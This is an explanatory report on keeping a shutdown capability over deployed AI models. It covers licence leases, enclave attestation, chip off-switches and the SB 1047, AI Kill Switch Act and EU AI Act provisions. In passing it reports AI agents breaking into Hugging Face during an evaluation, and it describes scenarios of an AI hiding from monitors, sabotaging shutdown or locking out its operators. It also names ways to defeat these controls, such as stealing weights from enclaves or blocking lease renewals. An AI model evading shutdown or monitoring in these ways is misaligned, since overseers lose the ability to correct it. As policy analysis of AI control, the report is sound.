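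Ordinary business software often needs a licence from its supplier. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, licenses some of its enterprise software with an approach that a developer could also use for a model. The customer's computers borrow licences from a licence server for a fixed time. According to Luk's technical blog (2021), customers using an earlier version could set that time between ten minutes and seven days, with a default of one day.

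How soon a developer can stop a model depends more on who runs the licence server than on the length of each loan. NVIDIA lets customers use a licence server in its cloud or install one in their own data centre, and recommends the second option where a company's policies require it. NVIDIA can refuse the next loan if the server is in its cloud, but a server the customer runs can keep lending licences every day until its own licence file expires, and those files are valid for three years. A developer that licensed a model through a customer-run server on the same terms might have to wait up to three years for a copy to stop, even if the copy renewed its licence daily.

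Licences can also give the developer more selective control than the claims tool's single API key. If each insurer ran its own licensed copy, the developer could refuse to renew one insurer's licence without affecting the others.

### Downloaded open weights

Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model on which Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model, is an example of the third arrangement. Its developer can stop releasing new versions, remove the download page and ask other websites to take down their copies. These steps would make Kimi K2.5 harder for new users to find, but they would not affect anyone who already had the file, or Composer 2.5, which has its own weights.

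The developer might also have a legal claim against somebody who broke the model's licence. But it would first have to find that person, and people who download a model don't usually report what they do with it. A court order would stop only the people who received the order and obeyed it.

The developer also cannot add an effective licence check after releasing the weights, because any compatible software can load them. If the developer released a new program that refused to run Kimi K2.5 without permission, users would keep using the program they already had. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which researchers ran a DeepSeek model, whose weights are also open, on specially protected hardware. That hardware can hide a model's computations from the computer's owner, but it gives DeepSeek no control, because the person who sets up the protection decides who holds the keys.

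### Encrypted weights and a key that the developer can withhold

To be able to switch off a licensed copy, a developer has to prepare before it hands over the weights. It can encrypt them so that the customer's copy is useless without a key. It then releases the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running, which is called remote attestation.

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor that other software on the computer cannot read or change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that such processors use keys built into the hardware to encrypt data before it leaves the chip. An administrator who copied the computer's memory would therefore get only encrypted data. Using enclaves to protect data during processing is called confidential computing.

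For a model on a customer's server, the exchange could go like this:

1. The customer's machine loads the developer's approved software into an enclave.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. It includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so the customer can't reuse an old reply.
3. The developer's key server checks that the signature came from a genuine processor and that the fingerprint matches the approved software.
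4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The exchange depends on the processor's secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which discusses using enclaves to check a chip's location, stresses that this key must exist only inside the enclave. Anyone with a copy could forge the chip's replies.

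Once the enclave has the decryption key, the developer can't take it back. The approved software therefore holds a licence lease, a time-limited permission that it must keep renewing, and automatically erases the key and the decrypted weights if the lease runs out. A customer can't get around this by installing a version that ignores the lease, because the altered software would have a different fingerprint and the server would not send it the key.

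The software also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back. It must prevent the customer from saving the enclave's state while the lease is valid and then restoring it later or running it on a second machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the protections against this state continuity and anti-cloning guarantees, and argues that they matter for AI governance because they prevent covert copying.

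### How long a revoked copy keeps running

Suppose a copy renews its lease every r hours, and each renewal lets it run for L hours from that moment. If the developer revokes its permission, the copy keeps running for between L hours (just after a renewal) and L − r hours (just before the next one). The average is L − r/2 hours if the developer is equally likely to act at any moment between renewals.

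A broken connection uses up the lease in the same way. At worst, the connection fails just before a renewal, when the copy has only L − r left on its lease. The product will therefore keep working through any outage shorter than L − r, and may keep working through a longer one if the copy renewed its lease shortly before the connection failed.

| Lease length (L) | Time between renewals (r) | Longest a revoked copy can run (L) | Average (L − r/2) | Lost connection the product is sure to survive (L − r) |
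|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 21 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

An insurer with an average share of the claims tool's traffic sends one request every four seconds. The 24-hour lease would allow it about 18,900 more requests on average, and the one-hour lease about 790.

The shorter lease looks much better only while the licence server is working. If the server failed completely for eleven and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI's fault in April 2026 lasted, every copy with a one-hour lease would stop, while all those with a 24-hour lease would keep running.

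Renewing a lease more often does little to improve the trade-off between tolerating lost connections and stopping revoked copies quickly. With a 24-hour lease renewed every minute, the product could keep working through a lost connection of almost 24 hours, but a revoked copy could also keep running for almost 24 hours.

The developer can stop a copy of the model sooner if the customer leaves the connection open. When the copy requests a licence renewal, the licence server could reply with an order to stop immediately. A copy that renews every six hours would stop within six hours, and after three hours on average. But a customer that wants to keep the model can block the connection, and the software can't distinguish a blocked connection from a broken one.

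In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) gives a similar reason for using expiring licences in his proposed off switch for AI chips. He writes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection. In an emergency, he says, somebody could carry new licences to the chips on a storage device.

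An air-gapped server would always have to renew this way. If a courier brought a new 45-day lease every 30 days, the model would keep running even if the courier was up to 15 days late. But a revoked copy could run for up to 45 days after revocation, and would run for 30 on average. That delay is far too long to stop a cyberattack, though it might be acceptable in a dispute over payment or over how an insurer words its letters.

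### Which parts companies already sell

Companies already sell products that can encrypt weights and release the key after attestation. Intel and AMD make processors with enclaves, and NVIDIA's H100 AI chip also supports them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside an enclave and lets outsiders check which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved. The paper adds that Anthropic has published a technical approach to something similar.

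These protections are also available for Gemini, a leading model, when it runs on customers' premises. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes using confidential computing and remote attestation to protect the model's weights, and Google Cloud sells the product with NVIDIA chips that support confidential computing. Google presents this as protection for its weights and its customers' prompts, not as a way to shut the model down. But a company that already controls which machines can decrypt a model would need little new technology to make that permission expire.

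According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, confidential computing for AI typically needs both an enclave and restricted input and output channels, so that nobody can extract the weights through those channels.

Protecting a model on an individual's device is at an earlier stage. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports a test of enclave technology from Arm, whose processor designs most phones use. DistilLock, a research system from 2025, keeps a company's model in an enclave on the user's device, where the model can train a second one without exposing its own weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to the hardware of a single device, and claims that the idea is new. This would prevent a customer from copying the weights to another machine, but the original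 copy could run forever unless it also needed a lease.

### Locking the chip instead of the model

None of these measures would affect an open-weight model, because its weights are not encrypted. But an open-weight model still needs processors, and some researchers have proposed building the off switch into those. Under this proposal, often called offline licensing, a chip would do a limited amount of work and then stop or slow down until somebody renewed its licence.

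Petrie proposed a simple form of this in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Manufacturers would add the licence check by updating the firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain common security features. An attacker with expensive equipment might still get around the check, but would struggle to do so reliably on thousands of chips.

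His 2025 design would be harder to defeat because it puts thousands of separate locks, which he calls security blocks, on each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data. Every block has an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. It then produces a random number, and whoever authorises the chip's use signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

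An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. The blocks also count operations instead of hours, so they don't need a reliable clock. A disadvantage is that a chip left idle but switched on keeps its unused allowance, so its licence doesn't expire on a set date.

Nobody has shown that such a chip works, since Petrie's paper presents a design but no test. Even the simpler proposals need manufacturers to cooperate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, says their cooperation would probably require regulation or a treaty.

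NVIDIA does offer a way to find its chips. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool to verify where their chips are. The software estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

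The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected smuggling. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. But the Act would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he would introduce a bill within weeks to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026, he was still planning to introduce a licensing bill the following year.

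A chip lock would stop everything running on the chip, not just the model. In most proposals, a regulator or a group of governments would control the lock, not the model's developer. The lock would not work on chips that people had already bought unless their owners installed new firmware, and it would not stop small models that run on ordinary computers.

### Customers who can open the machine

The main weakness of an enclave on a customer's premises is that the customer has physical access to the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that enclaves protect against hostile software, even software that controls the operating system, but their design doesn't secure them against a physical attacker. Hardware makers and cloud operators therefore provide confidential computing together, with the cloud operator guarding the building. When a licensed model runs on the customer's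 own servers, the customer guards the building, and the customer may be the one the developer wants to stop.

Attackers can sometimes learn secrets without opening the chip. *Hypertheft*, a 2024 study, described how to steal model weights from an enclave by watching patterns in its encrypted data. A customer who extracts the weights has the equivalent of an open-weight model, so the lease no longer matters.

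These attacks take skill and money, so how well a lease protects the developer depends on the customer. An insurer is unlikely to hire chip specialists to keep a claims tool running when it could switch to an open-weight model for free. A government that regards the model as a military asset might well make the effort. Leases therefore seem useful for enforcing contracts with ordinary companies, but much less useful for keeping a dangerous model from a determined state.

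### Attacks on the off switch

Anyone who gains control of a remote off switch can use it against the people who depend on the model. NVIDIA's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that would require such features, and its technical objections have not always proved correct. Former congressional staff say the company told them in 2025 that it couldn't build a way to locate its chips, but it now sells a tool that does so.

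But the security concern is sound, and Petrie, who wants off switches, describes the same danger. Anyone who stole the keys used to sign licences could authorise any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

An attacker might be able to stop the model without the keys, by taking the licence server offline. With a one-hour lease renewed every 15 minutes, an hour's outage would stop every copy. With a 24-hour lease renewed every six hours, no copy would stop until the server had been down for more than 18 hours. A short lease therefore makes the licence server a more attractive target and the product less reliable.

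A government could also order the developer to stop renewing leases. In a briefing, NEPIC warns British companies that a foreign supplier can shut down a service even if the model is hosted in a British data centre. It cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off British users too. A lease would extend that power to servers in the customer's own building. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether its location feature could give the United States a backdoor, which NVIDIA denies.

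Petrie suggests protecting the switch by requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys. Suppose three organisations, including the developer, each held a key, and any two could renew a lease. A thief would need two keys to issue false renewals, and a government would have to make two organisations refuse to renew before it could stop the model. The developer would also need one of the other two to refuse before it could stop a dangerous copy.

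Many customers that run models on their own premises would still object, because they chose to do so to avoid depending on a supplier. Google advertises its air-gapped version as offering "complete sovereignty". A defence ministry that paid for that would be reluctant to accept a lease that let Google, or the US government through Google, stop the model by withholding renewal.

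## Bills that require developers to keep a shutdown capability

A developer can build a licence lease into a model before delivering it, or it can leave itself no way to stop the customer's copy. American lawmakers have tried to limit that choice. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and a federal bill with a similar aim has been before the House of Representatives since July 2026, but neither is law. The California bill covered only copies that the developer controlled, while the federal bill's text has no such limit.

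### What California meant by a full shutdown

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California bill, SB 1047. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, the Senate agreed to the final version the next day, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It counted a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model as a developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

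The bill would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model if the developer controlled it, and every derivative the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies "combined with other software", so the copy behind the claims tool and a copy on a server in an insurer's basement would both have been derivatives. Whether the developer had to be able to stop them depended on the word "controlled", which the bill did not define.

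A developer clearly controls a copy of its model on its own servers. It is less clear whether the developer controls a copy that it can stop only by asking someone else, as when Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock. A court might have treated that influence as control, or it might have considered only who could access the servers.

The bill also required each developer to write down the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not require the developer to be able to cut off one customer while serving the rest, so a single switch that shut down everything would have been enough. No developer would want to use that switch just to stop one insurer from sending unfair letters.

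### A separate duty for data centres

SB 1047 also applied to anyone who operated a large "computing cluster", meaning a set of networked machines that could train AI and perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

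An analysis for a California Assembly committee mentioned only computing resources used for training, but the bill's final text also covers those used to run models. If a developer rented its machines, the company renting them out would therefore also have been able to shut down the model. That would have been a useful backup if the developer refused to act or an intruder had taken over its systems.

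SB 1047's shutdown duty fits a cloud marketplace badly. Handling the claims tool's 50 requests a second takes far less computing power than training a covered model. If the tool uses a model on Bedrock, AWS runs that model, so the customer arguably doesn't control it. The developer might not control it either, in which case SB 1047 would have left nobody with a clear duty to be able to shut it down.

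The penalties were modest for companies of this size. A developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A cluster operator could be fined $50,000 for a first violation.

### The dispute over open weights

An earlier draft, quoted by thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described control in more detail. Under that draft, a full shutdown covered all copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or a cluster operator, including machines provided remotely by agreement. It made an exception for models offered under a licence granted to anyone without negotiation, which is how developers usually release open weights. In thezvi's view, the exception only made explicit what the bill had always meant.

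Companies that released or invested in open models were still worried. In August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company remained concerned about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. Meta said people had downloaded its Llama 3 model 20 million times since April. Nobody could find and stop 20 million copies, so a duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on releasing weights. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the "kill switch" requirement was an excessive burden and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones.

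Wiener replied that the shutdown provision applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise says that under the later text, a developer would not have had to shut down copies of released weights in other people's hands. Wiener was right, because "controlled" can hardly include a file on a stranger's computer, however the term is defined.

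Developers of open models had another reason to worry, because SB 1047 also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The prohibition covered even derivatives that the developer did not control. A developer that could never recall its weights would have needed to be very sure they were safe before releasing them. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the amended bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". That complaint seems fair, but it concerns the rules on release rather than the shutdown requirement.

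Andreessen Horowitz also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if the state's attorney general had it shut down. The draft the firm criticised listed a full shutdown and deletion among the possible remedies. The final bill mentions only injunctions in general, but a court could still have used one to make a developer stop a model. The shutdown provisions did not require the developer to warn its customers.

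### Which companies the federal bill covers

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office had published the text in a print dated ten days earlier, and press accounts of the introduced bill match that print on who must comply, what triggers an order and how large the fines are.

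The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, but they may then have a better chance of passing it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January, and House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus in November after the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety.

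The bill before the U.S. Congress does not define who must comply by asking who trained the model. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology or "a system that incorporates such technology".
- It makes the technology available to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

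A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer one only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The words "a system that incorporates such technology" can cover a company that hasn't trained anything. A cloud company that hosts a popular model could meet all three conditions. The integrator of the claims tool meets the first and probably the second, but to meet the third it would have to earn an average of $2.5 million a year from each of its 200 insurers. The insurers use the tool but do not offer it to anyone else, so they fail the second and third conditions.

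In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, reads the bill as aimed at model developers and "the initial systems builders". She expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold and thinks lawmakers may still clarify that ordinary deployers are not covered.

The revenue condition could exempt some new models. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model cannot meet the condition until the year after its release. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. This would matter most for a start-up with a single successful model, because a company that already qualifies through an older model must also be able to stop its other covered technology.

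The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, national security needs and "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The last factor would allow CISA to exempt open-weight models or write rules specifically for them.

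### What a covered company must be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern", and shut the technology down.

A developer that hosts its own model can already do most of what the bill requires, but it cannot separately cut off an insurer or a clerk who uses the model through an integrator's account. The bill does not define "user", so CISA would have to decide whether cutting off the integrator is enough.

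A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights, so the undefined term "shut down" cannot mean destroying every copy.

The sponsors did not want every problem to end in a total shutdown. CISA would have to consider requiring measures that match the severity of the risk: slowing the model, restricting access or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. But CISA would not have to require any of these measures, and it could write rules that require only the four capabilities. Switching to a backup from another supplier would also need the integrator's help.

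CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so a company might have to follow binding rules for three months before those standards were available.

### Whose copies the duty covers

SB 1047 repeatedly used the phrase "controlled by". The federal bill instead requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The word "of" could refer to several things, such as technology the company operates or technology it created, wherever that technology runs.

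If the federal bill means technology that the company operates, it works much like SB 1047, except that it also covers cloud companies that run other developers' models. The text gives some support to this reading, because the first condition for being a covered entity is operating the technology or a system that contains it. If the bill means technology that the company created, Anthropic would have to be able to stop every copy of Claude, including those on the Pentagon's classified networks. The drafters should have settled this point, because it determines whether some companies can obey the law.

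The table shows how both bills apply to five ways of hosting a model, assuming the developer earns enough from its own API to be a covered entity under the federal bill.

| Where the model runs | SB 1047: who has the duty, and could they comply? | AI Kill Switch Act: who has the duty, and could they comply? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer, which could comply. If it rents a large cluster, so must the cluster's operator | Developer, which could comply | Whether a "user" is the integrator, an insurer or a clerk |
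| Cloud marketplace, on the cloud company's machines | Possibly nobody | Cloud company, if it earned $500 million from the model, and it could comply. Perhaps also the developer, which would have to ask the cloud company | Whether a contractual right to have a model withdrawn counts as control, or as a technical capability |
| Classified network | Probably not the developer. A contractor with a large enough cluster might have the duty and could comply | Perhaps the developer, which could not comply. A contractor that met the revenue condition could | Whether DHS could order the military's copy to stop |
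| Licensed copy on the customer's premises | Developer, but only if it controls the copy, for example through a lease | Perhaps the developer, which could comply only if it had built in a lease | How quickly the copy has to stop |
| Open weights | Developer, for its own copies only, and it could comply | Developer, for a hosted service that qualifies. It could stop the service but not the downloaded copies | Whether CISA would exempt downloaded copies |

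California's SB 1047 would have given developers a small legal reason to give up control of models that run on a customer's premises. A developer that gave its licensed copies a lease would arguably have controlled them, and so would have had to be able to stop them promptly, while one that delivered the same model with no off switch would have had no such duty. The federal bill avoids this problem if it covers everything a company created, but it would then require a shutdown capability that many companies did not prepare for.

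A lease may also take too long to expire. SB 1047 required a prompt shutdown, while the federal bill sets no time limit for the four capabilities. CISA might accept a one-day lease as an emergency measure, but it seems unlikely to accept a 45-day lease on an air-gapped server.

On classified networks, SB 1047 suspended the developer's duties wherever they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. It also applied only to a "person", a term it defined to exclude government bodies, so an agency running its own cluster had no duty. The federal bill has no exception for military systems. Read broadly, it would require Anthropic to be able to disable Claude on those systems, and DHS could fine the company if it couldn't. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this ability, but a federal court found that it did not.

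### Emergency orders and fines

DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence first. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
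- Concealment, by the technology, of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate and may require any of the four capabilities. As Anadolu Agency explains, DHS would not get its own switch or direct access to anyone's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order.

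The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it had obeyed, and tell operators and users how the order might affect them, as far as practicable. For the claims tool, the developer could notify the integrator but would have to rely on it to tell the insurers. DHS would then check compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.

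A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If DHS doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. A model could therefore be off for a week before its developer got an answer. The company can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives no right of appeal to integrators or deployers, even though some of them might lose more from a shutdown than the developer would.

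The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Minor or technical violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days. DHS must consider good-faith efforts when it sets a fine, but the bill contains no defence for a company that tried to obey and could not. A developer that was ordered to stop a copy on somebody else's server and couldn't do it could owe $200 million after ten days. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

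### The two episodes behind the bill

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face breach and by the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DHS probably could not have issued an emergency order in either case.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI could argue that the breach isn't covered because its agents were still trying to complete the test when they broke into Hugging Face, so everything they did was part of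 the test.

DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI might then rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. DHS seems to have the better argument. A company should be excused when its model misbehaves inside a test, because the test is meant to find such behaviour, but there is little reason to excuse it once the model is attacking another company's live systems. Still, the sponsors introduced the bill in response to this breach and should not have left room for the argument. Anadolu Agency concludes that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the law, and Broadband Breakfast lists whether it would have as an open question.

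It is also unclear whether the bill would cover both models involved, because OpenAI had not yet released one of them. Broadband Breakfast understands the bill to cover only systems offered to third parties, but the text may go further. OpenAI would qualify as a covered entity through its other products, and it would then have to be able to stop any covered technology "of" the company. That could include an unreleased model if it cost enough to train.

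Even if the bill had applied, an emergency order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The duty to report an incident within 15 days would have been more relevant, but OpenAI disclosed its role sooner than that.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, deals more directly with models still in development. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

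The Fable 5 case fits the AI Kill Switch Act even less well. Nobody had died, and Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. The Amazon researchers' work on bypassing its safeguards might count as structured testing. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But "credible risk" appears only in the part about graduated measures. An emergency order requires that an incident has already happened, so the government might have had to use export controls against Anthropic anyway.

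### The case for the bill and its critics

Lieu and Moran point out that no federal law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to stop them. Lieu argues that this matters more now that AI not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as making financial transactions. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though few of those voters will have had a view on who should be able to stop a copy in somebody else's data centre.

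Supporters argue that the bill would not hold American companies back. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares off switches to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers. Rep. Ted Lieu likens the bill to crash testing and says it would not slow down how companies build their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bhargava, however, calls the capability expensive and burdensome to build, and notes that existing technology doesn't necessarily have it. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers has already done most of the work.

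Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. The timing of the Hugging Face breach supports his objection. But the bill also requires companies to keep the capability ready at all times, and they can use it without waiting for an order.

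He also fears that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and do nothing more. That could happen if CISA accepted a single switch for everything. The requirement to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use makes this less likely, because a company would have to keep adapting those controls as its customers and their behaviour changed.

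In discussing foreign competition, Thierer argues that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill's definition of a covered entity is not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer that earned enough from selling access to its model could qualify. But DHS may investigate abroad only where the applicable law permits, and an audit in China would be hard to arrange. Chinese open-weight models running on other people's computers would be even harder to regulate.

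The most serious objection is that the government could abuse this power. Thierer calls a mandated kill switch over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous", and *Reason* reports that lawmakers abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" after 2010, partly because of worries about free speech. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* adds that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Defenders can reply that the bill requires proportionality and gives companies the right to go to court. They can also argue that rejecting the bill would not remove the danger, since the government got Fable 5 withdrawn without it and never published its legal basis. But if the aim is to restrain the government as well as the models, a shutdown order should probably lapse after a few days unless a judge approves it. Under the current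 text, the order stays in force while the company appeals.

### Orders that a company cannot carry out

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, and dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. If this happened in a data centre the developer controlled, staff could still cut the power. A more realistic problem is that a developer can't do this when its model runs in someone else's building.

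Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can take a released model and change whatever they want. He called this "a difficult problem" but did not rule out including such models in an alert system later. His description of the bill is right in practice for a developer that only publishes weights, because it doesn't operate a service. But the bill has no exemption for open weights, so a company that both releases a model and sells hosted access to it would need CISA to confirm that the downloaded copies don't count.

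Bhargava says that many deployers further along the supply chain lack the technical ability to build what the bill requires into these systems. She says the revenue condition will exclude most of them. That holds for the insurers, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can switch off. A large integrator might earn $500 million from a product built on another company's model. It could stop its own product from sending requests to the model, but it could not shut the model down for anyone else.

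CISA could solve the problem by requiring each company to stop only the copies it operates. No company would then face a fine for failing to stop a copy it had no way to stop. But the bill would not cover everyone who operates a copy. If an insurer ran a licensed copy in its own building for its own clerks, only the insurer could switch it off immediately, and DHS would have no power under the bill to order it to do so.

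## Dividing the duty among developers, hosts and deployers

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the company that trained a model, the company that built a product around it and the organisation that uses the product. An insurer that uses an AI system, for example, will sometimes have its own legal duty to stop using it. Lawmakers in Montana and Britain have considered placing a shutdown duty on companies that let AI control critical infrastructure, or on the operators of data centres.

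### Stopping a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for systems. The developer is responsible for the model, and the integrator is responsible for the system as its "provider". The main rules about stopping a system apply only if it is high-risk, a category that includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU that put their models or systems on the EU market.

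The claims tool is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance but not settling claims for car repairs. If the integrator added a feature that priced health insurance, the tool would have to meet the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's *Article 14* would then require the integrator to let the people overseeing the tool interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", as far as that is appropriate and proportionate. The tool must halt in a safe state. The integrator can build the button into the wrapper or tell insurers how to set one up themselves. A button that only sent the model a stop instruction would be a poor way to comply. It would be better to stop the wrapper, hold any unsent payments and show the clerk which steps the tool had finished.

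If the integrator had reason to think the tool broke the Act's rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* would require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately and inform the insurers. An integrator that runs the wrapper can disable the tool wherever the model is hosted.

Insurers have a simpler duty, because they can stop using a tool without knowing who trained the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an insurer must suspend its use of the tool if it has reason to think the tool may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the integrator or distributor, and the national regulator.

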